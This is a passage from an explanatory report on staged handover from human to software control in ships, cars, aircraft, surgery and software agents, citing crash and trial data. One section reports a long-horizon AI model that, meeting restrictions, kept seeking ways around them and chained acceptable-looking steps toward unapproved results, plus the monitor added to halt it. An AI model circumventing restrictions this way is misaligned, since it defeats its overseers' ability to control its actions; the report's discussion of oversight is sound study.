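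The Japanese ships still carry crews, so their approval has not yet tested the Code's hardest case, in which a master ashore is responsible for a ship with no one aboard. To run the ships on an international route, the owner would need approval for the new waters, and until the Code becomes binding, the destination country could apply its own conditions.

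## Staged handover in cars, aircraft, medicine and software agents

Other machines also pass from human to software control in steps. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) reviews scales for cars, aircraft, drones, surgical robots, factories and telecommunications networks. Many of these scales run from 0 to 5. At the lowest level, a person assesses the situation, decides and acts. The system takes over more of this work at each step, until the person at most oversees the system.

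### The general sequence

Most of these scales fit a sequence of five stages. Each stage needs its own evidence before it starts and its own way to reverse the handover if it goes wrong.

| Stage | Evidence needed first | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Its advice is accurate in real conditions | The person ignores it |
| AI acts with approval | People reject its proposals when they are wrong | The person refuses and does the job by hand |
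| AI acts under supervision | Supervisors notice mistakes in time to correct them | An override that works immediately |
| AI acts alone within limits | It recognises its limits and can reach a safe condition without help | A fallback state, after which a person takes over |
| The limits are wider | It performs well in the new conditions | The operator restores the old limits |

The answer to the first test for an AI captain changes when the AI starts to act under supervision, and the answer to the second changes when it starts to act alone. HiNAS steered the Prism Courage under supervision. With the empty bridge that Polaris is studying, the software would act alone within limits.

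A system's stage shows what it is allowed to do, not how well it does it. Baker and Phillips quote a similar distinction from space engineering, where autonomy levels assign roles to people and machines, and readiness levels describe how mature the technology is.

Ideally, a system has a way to fall back to a safe state before it gains any authority. On Baker and Phillips's proposed scale, a level 0 satellite leaves every decision to controllers on the ground, but it can already switch itself into a safe mode when something goes wrong. It may not deal with faults without approval until level 3, and even then the ground must approve its mission plans.

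### Cars and the driver on call

SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the scale that the car industry generally uses, a standard called J3016:

- **Level 0, no automation:** the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- **Level 1, driver assistance:** the car controls either its steering or its speed.
- **Level 2, partial automation:** the car controls both, while the driver watches the road throughout.
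- **Level 3, conditional automation:** the car does all the driving in certain conditions. The driver may look away but must take over when the car asks.
- **Level 4, high automation:** the car does all the driving in certain conditions and deals with failures itself, for example by pulling over.
- **Level 5, full automation:** the car can drive wherever a person could.

Cars largely skip the approval stage, because a driver has no time to approve each movement of the wheel. At levels 1 and 2, the car acts under the driver's supervision. At levels 3 and 4, it drives itself within limits, but a level 3 car still relies on its driver when something goes wrong.

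That makes level 3 the hardest to get right. A level 2 driver should already be watching the road, and a level 4 car doesn't need a driver. A level 3 driver may be reading when the car signals for help, and then has seconds to understand the traffic and take control. The car also has to detect early enough that it needs help. Constrained autonomy on ships has the same difficulty.

In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton measured how long drivers took to respond when an automated car asked them to take over. The study put 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, and the car sometimes made this request when there was no emergency. The median response time was about 4.6 seconds when they were watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from 2 to almost 26 seconds.

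A car at that speed covers about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and 800 metres in 26. Under the response-time condition used for ships, the car would have to give nearly half a minute's warning to allow for the slowest driver. It could give that much warning of the end of a motorway, but not of a ladder that has just fallen off a lorry. Drivers may respond faster in an emergency, but a driver who has taken the wheel may not yet understand the traffic.

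UN Regulation 157, which sets international rules for automated lane-keeping, therefore requires a fallback. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop itself. Except in a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop. An approved level 3 car thus needs some of the abilities of a level 4 car.

Ships often have more time than cars to hand over control, such as the ten minutes in the earlier worked example, so an officer on call is more practical than a driver on call, at least in open water.

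### The crash record of driverless taxis

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs level 4 taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
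| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

An independent study found a similar pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

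Where the cars drive affects these comparisons. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Lower speeds make injuries less likely. Waymo adjusts its figures for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive, and leaves out freeways, but acknowledges that no comparison is perfect.

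Jacobs also notes that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so beating it is easier than beating an attentive driver. One study of insurance claims used a somewhat harder standard, drivers of newer cars with modern safety aids. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 90% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

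Many driverless cars are also empty, so nobody in them can be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless and human-driven crashes above a minimum severity. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars probably make Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better than its driving alone would. They matter less for the IIHS count of police-reportable crashes, because a crash can be police-reportable without an injury.

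A distance of 271 million miles is still too short to show whether the cars prevent deaths. American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles over all types of road, or between three and four over that distance. By the 3/n rule, even a record with no deaths would show only that the rate was probably below one in 90 million miles, close to the human average. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault.

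Crash counts can also miss bad driving that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company issued a software recall in December 2025, though its recall filing listed no collisions. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the federal road-safety regulator later began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had installed the new software.

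These results are strong evidence for one company's cars in the places where they operate, but not for driverless cars in general. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems have fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the whole industry.

### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into three levels, each with two parts:

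- **Level 1, assistance to people:** AI improves what the crew can perceive (1A) or helps them choose what to do (1B).
- **Level 2, teamwork between people and AI:** AI carries out tasks under a person's direction (2A) or works with the person towards a shared goal and adapts as the situation changes (2B).
- **Level 3, advanced automation:** AI decides and acts, and a person either can override it (3A) or cannot (3B).

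EASA made its scale for techniques such as machine learning, so it excludes conventional automation such as the autopilots and automatic landing systems that pilots have used for decades. Level 1 matches the advice stage. Level 2 covers both approval and supervision, so a Level 2 system may or may not wait for a pilot's permission. Level 3A would include a system that acts alone while a person can still step in.

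In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which cover the lower levels, 1 and 2. In its roadmap, EASA expects autonomous airliners no earlier than 2035. No airliner is known to carry passengers with an approved level 3 AI system in command.

Airlines and manufacturers have also looked at letting one of the two pilots rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, which is close to the empty bridge. A study for EASA concluded in 2025 that there was not enough evidence that this would be as safe, with current cockpits, as having two pilots at the controls. The concerns included the remaining pilot falling asleep or becoming ill, and the time the resting pilot would need to wake up and take over.

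Aviation has a long record of reliable automation but has not moved quickly towards removing pilots. This is partly because accidents on large airliners are so rare that, as with ships, a trial without accidents is little evidence of safety.

### Medicine

Baker and Phillips also describe the scale that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed for surgical robots in 2017. Its six levels depend on who performs the work and who makes the decisions:

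- **Level 0, no autonomy:** the surgeon controls every movement, perhaps through a robot that copies it.
- **Level 1, robot assistance:** the robot guides or steadies the surgeon's hand.
- **Level 2, task autonomy:** the robot performs a task that the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches.
- **Level 3, conditional autonomy:** the robot proposes plans, the surgeon chooses one, and the robot carries it out under supervision.
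- **Level 4, high autonomy:** the robot makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises.
- **Level 5, full autonomy:** the robot performs the whole operation without a person.

The level numbers again don't match those in other fields. At level 3, the surgeon must choose a surgical robot's plan, while a car chooses its own actions and the driver can look away. At level 4, a doctor still watches the robot, but a taxi may have nobody in it.

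Surgical robots that act by themselves are still mostly in laboratories. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had completed one stage of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the ducts and arteries, on eight pig organs without human help. All eight attempts succeeded, but with so few attempts the true failure rate could be as high as about 31%. The organs came from dead animals, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing.

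AI has gone further in diagnosis. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. Staff in an ordinary clinic receive an instruction either to send the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year, and no clinician has to interpret the image first.

In a 2018 study, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten American clinics and compared its answers with those of specialists who had more detailed images. Among the 819 people whose results they could analyse, the system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

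An error rate of that size would be unacceptable in a ship's lookout, but it can be acceptable here. The disease usually develops slowly, next year's test may find what this one missed, and many of these patients might otherwise have had no eye examination. The system also looks for only one disease, in adults not already diagnosed with it, and it cannot start treatment.

IDx-DR also shows that evidence can come from a trial instead of a long period of supervised use. Retinal disease is common among people with diabetes, so a trial of a few hundred patients could measure the error rate directly. Serious collisions at sea are far too rare for a trial of that size to measure their rate.

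### Software agents

A software agent is an AI program that carries out tasks on a computer, such as searching the web, writing code or changing files. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's agent scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, through Parasuraman and colleagues' model and the SAE levels for cars.

The framework adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who can take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user for advice and preferences. At level 4 the agent asks for approval only when it cannot continue alone or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user can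 watch the agent and shut it down, but cannot otherwise influence it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also has five levels, but was written for software security. It starts from the parts of Parasuraman and colleagues' model that deal with deciding and acting. The main differences are:

| | Feng and colleagues | *Builder, Defender, Breaker* |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a level | An agent, in a given environment | Each class of action, in each phase of a program's life |
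| What defines the level | The user's role | What the machine does and what the person does |
| Where approval appears | Mainly at level 4, for selected actions | At level 2, before every action |

"Approval" means something different on each scale. An agent that waits for permission before every action is at level 2 on the newer scale. On Feng and colleagues' scale it would be closer to level 1, where an agent may suggest an action but not carry it out until the user agrees. An agent at level 4 of their scale decides for itself most of the time.

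The newer scale seems more useful for deciding what to permit, because it sets a maximum level of autonomy for each class of action. An agent could read log files unsupervised but need approval before changing a firewall. Similarly, a ship's software might be allowed to steer in open sea but not in a strait.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice and need not rise with ability, a point that applies well beyond agents. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended on a harmless task. They propose that an outside body issue certificates capping an agent's autonomy. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, much as changes to an autonomous ship can reopen its approval.

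One proposed way to find an agent's level is to test it alone, then add human help until it reaches a required success rate. This would measure how much help the agent needs, but not whether a real user would notice when the agent was wrong.

### A pause and a return

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes moving a system back a stage and then forward again. The system was a model built to work by itself for very long periods. During limited, monitored internal use, OpenAI found behaviour that its tests had missed. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, where earlier models would have stopped. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but together led towards a result that nobody would have approved.

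OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task and can halt it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

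It then restored limited access under monitoring. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is the company's own account and includes no failure rates from before or after the changes, so it is better evidence that a pause is practical than that the new safeguards are sufficient.

Agents can also move up a stage without anyone formally deciding it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of its programming agent, Claude Code, increasingly let it act without their manual approval. Its longest stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The users may have learned where the agent is reliable or grown tired of clicking "approve", and an outside observer cannot tell which.

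### The case for stages

The main argument for stages is that they limit the harm from unforeseen mistakes. A problem in a small trial affects few people, and the operator can stop the trial. OpenAI's account fits this argument, since the company found the failures before giving more people access to the model.

Waymo has also narrowed the conditions in which its cars operate. In May 2026 it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data*, an Arizona news article. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company evidently did not wait for a crash there.

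Handing over control in stages also lets evidence build up. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo had about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. The fall is consistent with software that improves with use, though a 2025 change in federal reporting rules may account for part of it. Experience in one stage can also show where to limit the software in the next. A shipowner whose officers often overrule an AI adviser in fishing grounds has a reason to keep those waters outside the software's operating limits.

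### The case against stages

The most serious objection is that supervisors tend to become less attentive as the system improves. MAIB has made this point about ships' officers, and Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve an agent's requests without reading them.

Some simple arithmetic shows how a better system can then be less safe. If software makes a dangerous mistake at a rate e and the supervisor catches a share c of the mistakes, the rate of accidents is

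**accident rate = e × (1 − c).**

Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the supervisor catches 99% of them, leaving one accident every million miles. The developer then makes the software five times better, so it makes one dangerous mistake every 50,000 miles. The supervisor, who now has very little to do, catches only 90%. There is now one accident every 500,000 miles, twice as many as before. The numbers are invented, but a modest loss of attention is enough to cause this effect.

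The same formula shows why evidence from supervised use may not carry over to the next stage, since a good record reflects both the software and the supervisor. In the first case above, removing the supervisor would raise the accident rate a hundredfold. An owner therefore has to count the mistakes that people caught as well as the accidents.

Evidence may also fail to carry over to new places or longer tasks. OpenAI's existing tests missed the failures that appeared when its model worked for long periods. The IIHS results for Waymo's cars were also much less favourable in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

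People may also lose the skill they need to take control back. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, the rate was 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the fall appeared within months.

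Competition can push companies to move a system to the next stage before the evidence supports it. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times, "I wish it wasn't a robotaxi race, even though it is." The newspaper also reports that sceptics worry companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents. A staged system offers weak protection if the company that wants to advance also decides what counts as a failure.

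Early stages can also cause harm. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, warned in Fortune (2025) that gradual release may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the risks of internal development and testing also grow as models become more capable. A small trial limits harm only if the system cannot get out of it, which is easier to guarantee for a ship in a marked test area than for an agent that can reach the internet.

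Loss of attention is mainly a problem when people have to watch a system that rarely fails. It is a weaker objection to systems that only give advice, because the person still does the work, and to systems that need no supervisor. This suggests skipping the middle stages, where a person supervises the system.

### Skipping the supervised middle

In about 2013 Google let employees use a system that drove their cars on highways while they were supposed to watch the road. Cameras in the cars showed some of them using their phones, putting on make-up and sleeping. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, said in 2017 that it had stopped developing features that depended on the driver taking over. Waymo aimed for cars that needed no driver, and began service in a small part of the Phoenix area.

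Waymo's own trained staff supervised its cars from behind the wheel during testing, and 25 of the 89 police-reportable crashes that IIHS counted occurred in supervised use. But the company skipped the stage of selling a product that customers would have to supervise. That avoids much of the problem, because an employer can train test drivers, limit their shifts and monitor them, which a carmaker can hardly do with its customers.

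In medicine, IDx-DR is similarly limited to one disease and one decision. In aviation, Garmin's emergency system Autoland, which American regulators first approved in 2020, can choose an airport, fly there and land if the pilot becomes incapacitated. It has full control, but only when the alternative may be a crash.

This approach makes the boundary very important. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways but entered one near San Francisco because of a routing error. It stopped in a traffic lane because there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, a car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The Waymo had detected that it could not continue, but stopping there created a new danger,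 as it can for a ship in a busy channel.

Evidence from a small area also applies mainly to that area, so the operator has to gather new evidence for each extension and may find that only harder places remain. For ships, the natural starting point would be a short, sheltered crossing with few small boats, though the Yara Birkeland's missed timetable suggests that even such a route is hard to run without people aboard. If a crewless cargo ship breaks down, someone has to reach her before she drifts into danger, whereas a taxi can wait at the kerb for a technician.
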